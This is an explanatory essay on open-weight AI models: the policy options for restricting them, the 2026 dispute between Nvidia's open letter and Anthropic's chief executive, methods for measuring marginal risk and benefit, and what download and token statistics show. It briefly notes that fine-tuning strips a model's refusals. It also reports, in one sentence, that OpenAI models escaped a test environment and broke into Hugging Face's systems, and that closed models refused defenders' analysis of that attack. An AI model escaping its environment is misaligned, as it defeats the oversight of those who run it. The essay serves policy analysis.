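# The practical benefits of open-weight AI models and the case for restricting them

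## What open-weight models are and what restricting them could mean

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what it does. To answer a user's question, a computer combines the text with billions of these numbers in a long series of multiplications and additions. Developers of closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, keep the weights on their own servers and let others use the model only through an app or a paid interface. Other developers, including Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish the weights. Businesses, researchers and hobbyists build on the published weights, and since 2019 developers and governments have argued over whether some models are too dangerous to publish. Most of that argument concerns frontier models, the most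 capable ones at a given date.

### Running and changing a published model

Training accounts for nearly all the expense of a model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, and adapting them costs far less than training a new model. One way to adapt them is fine-tuning, which continues the training briefly on new examples, such as text in a language the developer neglected. Quantization stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine, pruning removes some of the weights, and merging combines several models into one. Each of these methods produces a derivative model, which its maker can also publish.

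A model with 8 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 gigabytes. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits each loses some quality but shrinks the model to 4 gigabytes, small enough to run on a good laptop. A model with 65 billion weights takes up 130 gigabytes at 16 bits and needs several specialised chips or a rented server.

Suppose a small clinic wants to turn its doctors' dictation into draft notes. With a closed model, it would send patients' details to someone else's servers. With an open-weight model, the clinic's technician downloads the weights to a machine in the building and fine-tunes them on a few hundred old notes so that the drafts follow the clinic's format. The technician can then disconnect the machine from the internet, and no patient record leaves the premises. If the developer goes bankrupt or loses interest in the product, the clinic's copy will still work as before.

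The developer does not know that the clinic exists and cannot see what the staff type. If it discovers a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but it cannot install the correction on the clinic's machine or take the model back. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies. Bengio and colleagues regard deletion as a significant barrier to casual misuse, though a motivated person can still find a copy elsewhere. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that no single party controls.

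A fraudster who downloads the same model gets the same privacy and permanence as the clinic. Developers' safeguards against misuse are also much less effective on open-weight models. Monitoring and account bans work only where the developer runs the model. A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals, but a user can remove them by fine-tuning and share the modified model. The difference from closed models is one of degree, since users also find prompts that get round a closed model's refusals. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), says that the largest and most heavily used open-weight models tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands to remove them have more effect than on a private laptop.

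### The range between closed and open

Developers have many choices besides secrecy and full publication. Irene Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) draws on that scale to reject the choice between "open" and "closed" as a false dichotomy. Bengio and colleagues use seven levels. Google's Flamingo is at the first, fully closed level, because outsiders could not use it at all. At the second, users could reach the image generator Midjourney v7 only through its own application. At the third, programmers could connect their own software to Claude 4 through an application programming interface (API). At the fourth, OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-5 through the API without releasing the weights. At the fifth, anyone can download the weights, as with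 Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. The last two levels add the training data and code, first with limits on use and then without.

Structured access is in the middle of this range. The developer gives chosen users deeper access than the public has, but does not publish the weights. For instance, a laboratory might let vetted researchers probe a model's inner workings. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits the idea to Shevlane and says its purpose is to let the developer enforce rules on use, monitor what users do and revoke access. The developer can reverse any widening of access as long as the weights stay on its servers, but not once the public has them.

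"Open source" is a stricter term than "open weight", although companies and newspapers often use it for any model with downloadable weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share an open-source AI system for any purpose without asking permission. Its definition also covers the training code, information about the training data and, where the law allows, the data itself. Meta called Llama 2 open source in 2023, but Fortune (2023) reported that its licence required any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users to seek Meta's permission and barred users from improving rival language models with it. The OSPO Alliance (2025), which promotes open-source practice in organisations, lists Llama and Mixtral among the models that don't meet the definition and gives OLMo as an example of open-source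 AI.

A clinic that uses a model to take notes needs only the weights and a licence that permits medical use, so the distinction between open-weight and open-source models hardly matters to it. A scientist who wants to know which texts led a model to learn something false also needs the training data. Misuse requires only the weights, so the policy debate is about open-weight models, whether or not they are open source.

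### Four meanings of restriction

People who argue about "restricting open models" may have any of four policies in mind, and each would affect the clinic differently.

A government can restrict some users' access to some existing models, for example by forbidding public hospitals to run models from a particular country or ordering hosting sites to take a model down. Downloaded copies would remain, so such an order mainly affects people who obey the law. A hospital would have to switch to another model, while a criminal with a saved copy could keep using it. For this reason, NTIA judged that restrictions can work best before a given capability appears in any open-weight model.

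A government can instead set conditions on future releases without restricting existing models. The developer might have to test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing it, release it in stages, or submit its licence to an agency for approval. The clinic would keep its current model but get the successor later. It might also have fewer successors to choose from, since small developers would be less able than large ones to afford the tests.

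A stricter policy forbids open release above some level of capability. The public could still use the strongest models, but only on the developer's servers, and the clinic could not run future models above the limit in its own building. The policy's effects depend heavily on how officials set that limit. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI counted only models with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) as potentially dangerous "dual-use foundation models". Meta later released a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters that beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a number of benchmarks. A limit based on size alone would have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. NTIA recommended that officials also consider training data, computing power and measured performance on particular tasks, which would make the limit better but much harder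 to administer.

The most far-reaching policy would limit frontier development itself, for example by capping the computing power used for training. It would apply to open and closed developers alike, and could still leave them completely free to publish any model below the limit. The clinic would notice no change at first, because open-weight models have usually trailed the leading closed ones by some months.

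Evidence that clinics rely on today's open models therefore bears directly on a proposal to take those models away from them, but much less directly on a limit for models that nobody has built yet.

### From GPT-2 to DeepSeek R1

The first large public dispute over withholding a language model's weights concerned GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* and said it would withhold the full version for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. OpenAI chose a staged release, in which a developer releases a model in steps as evidence of safety accumulates. It published versions with 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August, then the full model in November.

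Outside researchers studied the model between releases, some with early access to the full version. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its writing on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, and the small final increase made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, from white supremacy to anarchism, showing that extremists could do the same. OpenAI still reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. Nine months without a visible disaster is weak evidence about stronger models, but the episode does show that a developer can learn something between stages if nobody else publishes first. By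 August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the delay remained effective partly because those groups chose not to release the full-sized model.

Meta tried a different compromise with its first LLaMA models in February 2023. It offered four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion weights, under a non-commercial licence, and granted access case by case to researchers who applied (Meta, *Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). Within days the full model was on BitTorrent. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley called the leak predictable and asked whether Meta had considered an API or a closed test environment instead (U.S. Senate, 2023). They also acknowledged that open models help outsiders find and fix vulnerabilities and keep a few corporations from dominating the field. Any scheme that gives weights to vetted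 outsiders is open to such a leak, because a single recipient can make the weights public by sharing the file. Meta dropped the vetting in July, when it made Llama 2 free for research and commercial use (Meta, 2023).

The executive order of October 2023 asked the Commerce Department, which includes NTIA, for advice on these models. NTIA took 332 public comments and reported in July 2024. It recommended that the government not restrict the wide availability of weights "at this time", but monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting later. It said officials should collect evidence, compare it with thresholds fixed in advance, and act if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what closed models and other existing tools make possible, and marginal benefit is the gain a release offers over the best remaining alternative.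 NTIA's *Background* chapter made the test stricter by counting only what future releases would add to the open-weight models already in circulation.

NTIA favored waiting mainly because it had too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It also argued that a ban would cut off the research that could settle the question. But it acknowledged that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so proof of a serious danger might come only after the dangerous model had been released. NTIA wanted officials to treat the leading closed models as an early warning and to track how long open-weight models took to match them, an interval it called the "policymaking runway". It admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of the risks.

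Six months later, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek (2025) published R1, a model for mathematics, programming and other tasks that need extended reasoning. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed on a par with OpenAI's closed model o1, and Bengio and colleagues describe the two as comparable on several benchmarks. The licence allowed commercial use and let anyone train other models on R1's answers. DeepSeek also released six smaller models made by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate the output of a large one.

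DeepSeek's R1 put a Chinese company near the front of the field, and anyone in the world could keep a copy of its weights. NTIA had warned that if developers in other countries kept publishing model weights, the risks would persist whatever the United States did. An American limit on open release would not have stopped DeepSeek. American officials could still have barred hospitals or government agencies from using R1, but that would have deprived those users of a capable model while everyone else kept their copies.

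## The argument from practical benefit and the main reply

Defenders of open release usually argue from use. Hospitals, software firms and universities already run open-weight models, so a government that restricts those models gives up a real good to prevent a harm that may never come. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People and organisations use open-weight models widely.
2. Their use is valuable.
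3. A restriction would destroy much of that value.
4. The risk of catastrophe that open release adds is small or unproven.
5. So the restriction is unjustified.

Critics mostly grant the first two premises. They reply that most of this use involves models too weak to cause a catastrophe, so a rule for the most capable future models would not affect it. They add that nobody can recall such a model after its release if the fourth premise turns out to be false.

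### The evidence each premise needs

Assessing the first premise requires measuring how much open models are used. Download figures are only a rough measure, because people can download a model and never use it. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave a more direct measure in early 2026, when he said that open models produce one in every four tokens (fragments of words) that AI generates (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, 2026). But this figure measures the volume of output, not its value, since a token in a spam message adds as much to it as one in a medical note.

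The second premise therefore needs separate evidence about results, such as the hours a clinic's doctors save or the mistakes that appear in their notes.

The third premise depends on what users would do after the restriction. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, an American open-weight model, 47.7 on its intelligence index, against 53.9 for Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An American firm that had to give up Kimi K2.6 could switch to Nemotron. It would lose the difference in value between the two models, plus the time and money spent switching. That loss may be much smaller than the whole value of Kimi, but it may still be large for a firm whose work depends on those six points.

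In the fourth premise, "small" and "unproven" are very different claims. Someone has to measure a risk to show that it is small, but the risk from any untested model is unproven. Anyone who relies on the weaker claim, that the risk is unproven, also needs a rule about who carries the burden of proof. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* proposes that governments permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only for an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. The permanence of a release counts against that default. If a government wrongly delays a harmless model, users lose only the benefits they would have had during the delay, but a government that wrongly permits a dangerous model cannot get it back.

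Proof that the added risk is small would not settle whether to restrict open-weight models, because even a tiny added chance of a large enough catastrophe could outweigh a great deal of ordinary convenience. The conclusion also depends on how one weighs the two.

### Existing models and future ones

The argument is strongest against rules that stop people using models they already have. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes two American bills of this kind. The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October 2026, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese AI models or buying software that relies on them. A clause in the Senate's draft defence bill would require the Defense Department to ban a list of Chinese models and models derived from them. Any agency that now runs such a model would have to replace it. The bills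 would do little to prevent misuse, though they might serve another purpose, such as keeping hidden backdoors out of government computers.

Under a rule on future models, users lose the value of the new model minus the value of the best thing they can still use, whether that is an older open model or a closed one. Suppose the clinic's present model saves its doctors 60 minutes of typing a day, and next year's model would save them 75. If no closed service meets the clinic's privacy rules, the doctors would lose 60 minutes a day under an order to delete the present model, but only 15 under a ban on publishing next year's model, because they could keep using the present one. If a closed service that saved 70 minutes then became acceptable to the clinic, they would lose only 5 minutes under the ban.

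This is the main point critics of open release make, and it is correct but incomplete, because the extra benefit of future models grows with time. If the United States had capped open release at the level of Llama 2 in July 2023, users would have lost almost nothing that month. Within a year they would have missed the small Llama 3 model that beat Llama 2 at a fraction of its size. By 2026 they would have been three years behind, unless they turned to closed or foreign models. Today's usage figures cannot show how much users would lose under a cap, because the loss depends on how long the cap lasts and how fast models improve.

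Conditions on release can sacrifice much less of the practical benefit than a cap. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks before publishing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A two-week wait would hardly affect the clinic, but it would be affected by a test so expensive that small developers stopped publishing, or by one that no open-weight model could pass, which would amount to a ban.

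Limits on frontier development also slow the arrival of new models without affecting copies already released. American controls on advanced chips already have partly this effect on Chinese developers. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and it expects that interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its computing access abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The clinic would wait longer for a better open model. A cap that applied to every developer would slow closed models too, so the clinic would not fall as far behind its competitors.

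### The dispute of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), it scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less to use than comparable models. Four days later Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that some American officials wanted to revive plans to keep Chinese models out of the country. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence. The White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials worried about harm to innovation had stopped both plans, but some of them had since left.

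Members of the administration took differing positions in the same week, defending open-weight models in general and accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model by distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for companies that copied models this way covertly and on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

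The industry answered on 24 July with Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that does not mention China. The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral and Hugging Face, and none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, joined over the following weekend. By 3 August, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the same letter on Microsoft's site, listed more than 270 names, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

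The signatories spend most of the letter on the second premise, that open models are valuable. They argue that a start-up or university can build on an advanced model without training one or paying the price of a frontier model for every task. They also argue that competition lowers costs, and that customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on a single supplier. In support of the third premise, they warn that "premature restrictions" would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas. They give no figures for how many organisations use open models or how much they gain.

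The letter's signatories depart from the usual argument on the fourth premise. They grant that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", rather than calling the risk small, because the developer loses control of the model and modified versions are hard to trace. They answer that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers', and that outsiders who can examine a model will find its flaws and develop safeguards. They add that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They compare open models with open-source software, which many people inspect and repair. The comparison is imperfect because a criminal, unlike a company offered a security patch, has no reason to install a safer version of a model.

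The letter's signatories recommend using frontier-scale models only for frontier problems and cheaper, specialised ones "everywhere else". This helps the critics, because if most everyday work needs only the cheaper models, limiting the open release of frontier models would not affect most of it. The signatories could reply that good small models are often derived from large ones, as when DeepSeek distilled six smaller models from R1, so limiting the release of the largest would eventually slow progress in the smaller ones too.

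Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models, and he conceded much of the letter's case. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said they widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He also agreed that targeted legal and commercial measures were the right answer to improper distillation. He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not prevent attacks, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

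Amodei rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought the opposite was "at least as likely". Amodei's example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while a defence such as a vaccine takes years to produce and distribute.

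The two texts are closer than the quarrel around them suggested. The signatories claimed that open models help defenders but never wrote "necessarily", so their claim is compatible with Amodei's worry that the same models may help attackers more. Amodei did not defend the ban that the letter opposed. Amodei's greatest fear, that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, has little to do with open weights, since such a government could train its best model in secret. Amodei proposed tighter chip controls and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation to counter that danger, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to counter misuse.

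Whether to release a model that fails such a test remains in dispute. The signatories acknowledge the risks but name no capability that would justify withholding weights. Amodei did not say what should happen to an open model that fails, though a test has little point if the developer can release the weights anyway.

The government did not impose the ban. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that in early August the White House settled on a voluntary scheme for reviewing closed models before release, and explicitly stated that nothing in the scheme restricts open models after release. Zhou found that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation.

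### Who stands to gain

Both sides had a financial interest. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, so it gains when more organisations run their own. Forlini (2026) reports in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of Nvidia's big customers, want to depend less on its chips, which would make users of open models more important to Nvidia. Replit, another signatory, builds its coding product on other companies' models. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". The model developers among the first signatories, including Meta and Mistral, already published weights.

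Anthropic sells access to closed models, was preparing to go public, and would face less competition if cheap open models disappeared. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source rivals. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American companies from competition but denied that this had ever been the goal. His own proposals also have commercial effects, since a crackdown on distillation would protect Anthropic's product from imitators and tighter chip controls would reduce Nvidia's sales.

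OpenAI and Google fit this pattern less neatly, because they signed a letter supporting their own competitors. Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared a precedent in which the government decides which models companies may offer. OpenAI had worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the same month the government effectively forced two Anthropic models off the market. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models whose hacking skills approached the best available, so the company's signature did not mean that it thought all open models were safe.

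These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they do not show that the claims are false. Each side's concessions deserve more trust than its other claims because it gained nothing commercially by making them. Amodei said a ban would be useless against misuse, and Nvidia admitted that nobody can take a released model back.

### Measuring the added risk

A study of risk can mislead without a baseline. In 2023, MIT researchers examined what information about building biological weapons people could find with language models, but not what the same people could have found on the internet. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, calls the study a cautionary tale because RAND and OpenAI later made that comparison and found that people with a language model did not do significantly better than people with the internet alone. These findings apply only to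 the models tested. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could no longer rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices build such weapons.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the demand for a comparison into six steps. One of their own examples is the use of AI to find flaws in software:

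1. Name the threat and the people behind it. Attackers, from lone hackers to governments, use a model to search programs for flaws they can exploit.
2. Describe the risk without open models. Attackers have long had automated tools for the job, such as fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until it breaks. They need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to close them all.
3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations scan their own code, pay outsiders who report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything.
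4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had successfully automated the search with an open model. A closed model would not clearly have been safer, because its provider struggles to tell an attacker from a security tester who asks the same question.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond. They can turn the same models on their own code, and they have better access to their own systems than an intruder has.
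6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools, and that more capable models will not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, the same six steps led them to the opposite conclusion. Users had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular people, the models ran on ordinary laptops and phones, and victims had already been harmed. They also checked seven earlier studies of different dangers against the six steps and found that six of the studies were missing at least one step. This did not show that those dangers were small, since an incomplete study may still have reached the right conclusion.

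The fourth step of the software example needed new evidence by 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June. It judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, and its full assessment placed the model below newer closed models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, at four to seven months for hacking tasks, down from the six to ten months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

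Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored below both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 rivalled other frontier models on general benchmarks, but British and American government testers found it significantly weaker at cyber tasks. Officials therefore have to test for each threat separately, because general ability does not imply hacking ability.

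Even if GLM-5.3 and a closed model found flaws equally well, the open release could add risk, because the closed model's provider can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. How much risk it adds depends on how often those measures stop a determined attacker. GLM-5.3 should also be compared with GLM-5.2, which attackers already had. The marginal risk of GLM-5.3 is what attackers can do with it beyond the best of these alternatives, minus what defenders can do to counter it. Benchmark scores measure part of what attackers gain and almost nothing of what defenders can do in response. Both assumptions in the sixth step should also be reexamined, since an attacker can now download a model close to the best that defenders have.

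Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge their method's limits. It covers only known kinds of deliberate misuse, so it misses unforeseen dangers, and it excludes scenarios in which AI systems themselves take control. It also doesn't provide a way to weigh the marginal benefits of a release against its marginal risks. Someone who completes all six steps will know more about the fourth premise but will still need evidence for the other three.

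### Measuring the added benefit

The benefits of open models should also be compared with what people could do without them. If a defender of open models argues that a terrorist could have found the information online, they also have to consider whether the clinic could have used a closed model. A critic who says the clinic could switch has to accept that an attacker might also switch and trick a closed model into helping.

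Open weights save a company the cost of training a model only if it would otherwise have trained one. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of chip time to train, worth about $6 million at early 2024 prices. A thousand companies that downloaded Llama 2 would not have saved $6 billion between them, because hardly any would have trained such a model themselves. Most would have paid for a closed service, used an older open model or done without. Each company's benefit is the difference between Llama 2 and the alternative it would have chosen.

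Sometimes closed models cannot replace open ones at all. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face asked commercial closed models to analyse the records of the attack, but they refused on security grounds, so it used open models on its own machines instead. The benefit of open models was large in this case because no closed model would do the work. It would shrink if developers of closed models gave vetted defenders a version that did not refuse, just as a new defence shrinks a marginal risk.

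Kapoor and colleagues also argue that open models may increase competition among companies that build applications, but are unlikely to reduce the dominance of the few firms that supply chips and computing power. They add that developers of open models see less of how people use their models, which makes the models harder to improve.

For models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, Bengio and colleagues write that the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. That is close to Amodei's concession, and few signatories of the July letter would object to it. For models that might be dangerous, Bengio and colleagues offer no general verdict, but they want developers to evaluate each model before publishing it, including versions that testers have fine-tuned to remove the safeguards, since an attacker would do the same.

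They also warn that small marginal risks add up. Suppose officials permit any release that raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by no more than 0.1 percentage points over the models already public. Ten successive releases could each add the maximum allowed and together raise the chance by a full percentage point. Any test that compares a new release only with the models already public has this weakness, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Officials could guard against it by also comparing each new model with those available on a fixed earlier date. For example, GLM-5.3 is only about two months of progress ahead of GLM-5.2, but two and a half years ahead of the open models that Kapoor and colleagues considered when they judged the risk low.

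## What download and usage figures show

The claim that people use open-weight models widely depends mostly on download counts from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights, and token counts from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models. Both sites have recorded enormous growth, but in very different models. Small, old models account for most of the downloads, while the open models that now lead on OpenRouter are recent and apparently mostly large.

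### How Hugging Face counts a download

A program that loads a model usually begins by requesting config.json, a small file that describes how the model's parts fit together. Hugging Face normally counts each request for that file as one download, according to its *Models Download Stats*. The weights may fill dozens of other files, which do not add to the count. Different rules apply to some formats, such as GGUF, which is used to run compressed models on ordinary computers. Every GGUF file counts, according to *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, a thread on the site's forum. Someone who copies a repository (a model's page with all its files) containing twelve compressed versions therefore adds twelve downloads.

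Hugging Face also counts a download each time a program requests a file's details without its contents, typically to check whether a saved copy is still current.

Automated systems inflate the figures for this reason. If a software company tests its product 200 times a day, each time on a freshly wiped machine that fetches the model again, it will add 73,000 downloads in a year, even if it has no customers. The clinic from the earlier example adds one download, disconnects its machine and uses the model for years. Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats* explains that, to reduce repetition in dataset counts, the site treats everything that one internet address fetches within five minutes as a single download. Its rule for models has no such step. In another forum thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, users also reported all-time totals that fell from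 one day to the next, which could not happen with a simple running total.

Download figures understate the use of models through hosting companies. A company that sells access to an open model can download the weights once, copy them to thousands of its own servers and answer requests from millions of people. Hugging Face records one download, or at most a few. It also doesn't count copies that people share by BitTorrent or within a firm.

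### Which models people download

Hugging Face published an analysis of its own site in summer 2026. According to The AI Wire's summary, *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), the number of public model repositories grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of the year. Of these, 85.6% have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, while 1.5%, or about 44,000, account for 99.2% of all downloads. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* found that, among the 3,000 most downloaded repositories, the top 100 accounted for 53.4% of downloads and the first alone for 9.1%.

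The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was downloaded 1.55 billion times in those seven months, though only 5,156 people had "liked" it on the site. The downloads average about 85 a second, or 119 for each of the 13 million users Hugging Face (2026) reported in the spring. Nearly all of these requests must come from software fetching or checking the model automatically.

The model has 22.7 million weights and dates from August 2021, according to Superlinked's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*. It converts a short text into a list of 384 numbers and cannot write sentences. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, which search software uses to find relevant documents. With a model like this one, a hospital's search box may return a page about tonsillitis when someone types "sore throat".

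Models with fewer than 1 billion weights have received 83% of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion have received 1%. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* notes that these shares cover only repositories that declare their size. All-time totals favour older models, which have had longer to accumulate downloads, but the pattern is similar for 2026 alone, when models with more than 70 billion weights received 3% of downloads.

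No model published in 2026 was among that year's 25 most downloaded, and thirteen of the 25 dated from 2022. This is partly because a model released in June had only a few weeks to accumulate downloads, but more time would probably not have helped much. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) tracked fifteen notable releases from June and July, the largest with 952 billion weights, and found that their original repositories drew a total of 4.3 million downloads in 30 days. At its average rate, the model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 gets that many in about 14 hours.

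Small models are popular among models that write text as well as among search tools like this one. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion weights drew more than 750 million downloads in 2025. Small models also did very well when Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) counted only downloads within a year of each model's release, which excludes most of the old favourites.

### Studies that clean the counts

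Researchers have tried to make download figures more informative by choosing carefully what to include. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses the complete weekly download history of 851,000 models on Hugging Face from June 2020 to August 2025, with more than 200 recorded attributes for each model. Its main finding is that Google, Meta and OpenAI once dominated downloads, but their share fell sharply as developers with no company affiliation gained ground. In the related data that Praas and colleagues used, Chinese models accounted for more than 45% of downloads of recent models in 2025.

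The ATOM Report (Lambert and Brand, 2026) goes further and excludes almost everything on the site except about 1,500 main language models, such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama. It combines downloads with counts of derivative models, shares of hosted use and test performance. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. Between November 2023 and March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, almost a billion of them for Qwen, while American models had 723 million.

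The download totals in these studies are not comparable. *Economies of Open Intelligence* covers 2.2 billion downloads over five years, only about 1.4 times as many as a single model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had in seven months of 2026. Growth in traffic may explain some of the difference, but the study probably also used a stricter count. theCUBE Research credits Qwen with about two billion downloads in those same seven months, twice what Lambert and Brand found for more than two years. This is presumably because theCUBE Research includes many Qwen repositories that Lambert and Brand leave out. Anyone who quotes "billions of downloads" in a policy debate should therefore say whose count it is and which models it includes.

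Derivative models are better evidence of use in one respect, because somebody had to make and publish them. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's summer analysis, reports 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's. Qwen had 2.6 times as many as all of Meta's models. Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. By the end of November the Qwen total had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's autumn report.

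Nearly all this work comes from outside Alibaba, whose Qwen team published only 54 of the 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF. But a conversion may take only a few minutes and leave the model's abilities unchanged, and most repositories attract almost no downloads. Automation also affects these counts. 凤凰网科技 reports that software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories of all kinds in September 2026.

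### Tokens on OpenRouter

Token counts measure hosted use, which download figures don't include. In OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), the open-weight share of tokens rises from 31% in the week of 1 December 2025 to 73% in the week of 9 November 2026 and 78% two weeks later. Some accounts put the share at about 20% for 2025, which is compatible with the 31% if the lower figure is an average over many months and the share was still rising in December. Averages for 2026 also need care because nearly half of the year's tokens came in its last eight full weeks.

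A rising share does not mean that customers abandoned closed models. OpenRouter's total grew so fast that closed models gained too:

| Week beginning | All tokens | Open-weight share | Open-weight tokens | Closed-model tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | 5.4 trillion | 31% | 1.7 trillion | 3.7 trillion |
| 23 November 2026 | 250 trillion | 78% | 195 trillion | 55 trillion |

Open-weight use grew roughly 116-fold in the year, and closed use about 15-fold.

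OpenRouter attributes the change to open models becoming good enough during 2026 to work as agents, which call a model repeatedly to complete a task, and to the very large number of tokens that agents use. At each step, an agent typically sends the model its earlier instructions, files and results again. In October the average agent request carried 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for requests from accounts that behaved like human users. Agents' share of all tokens rose from 19% in December 2025 to 79% in November 2026, although they made only 21% of the requests. Much of the growth in tokens therefore comes from processing the same text again, so token counts exaggerate the growth in completed work, much as automatic checks exaggerate downloads.

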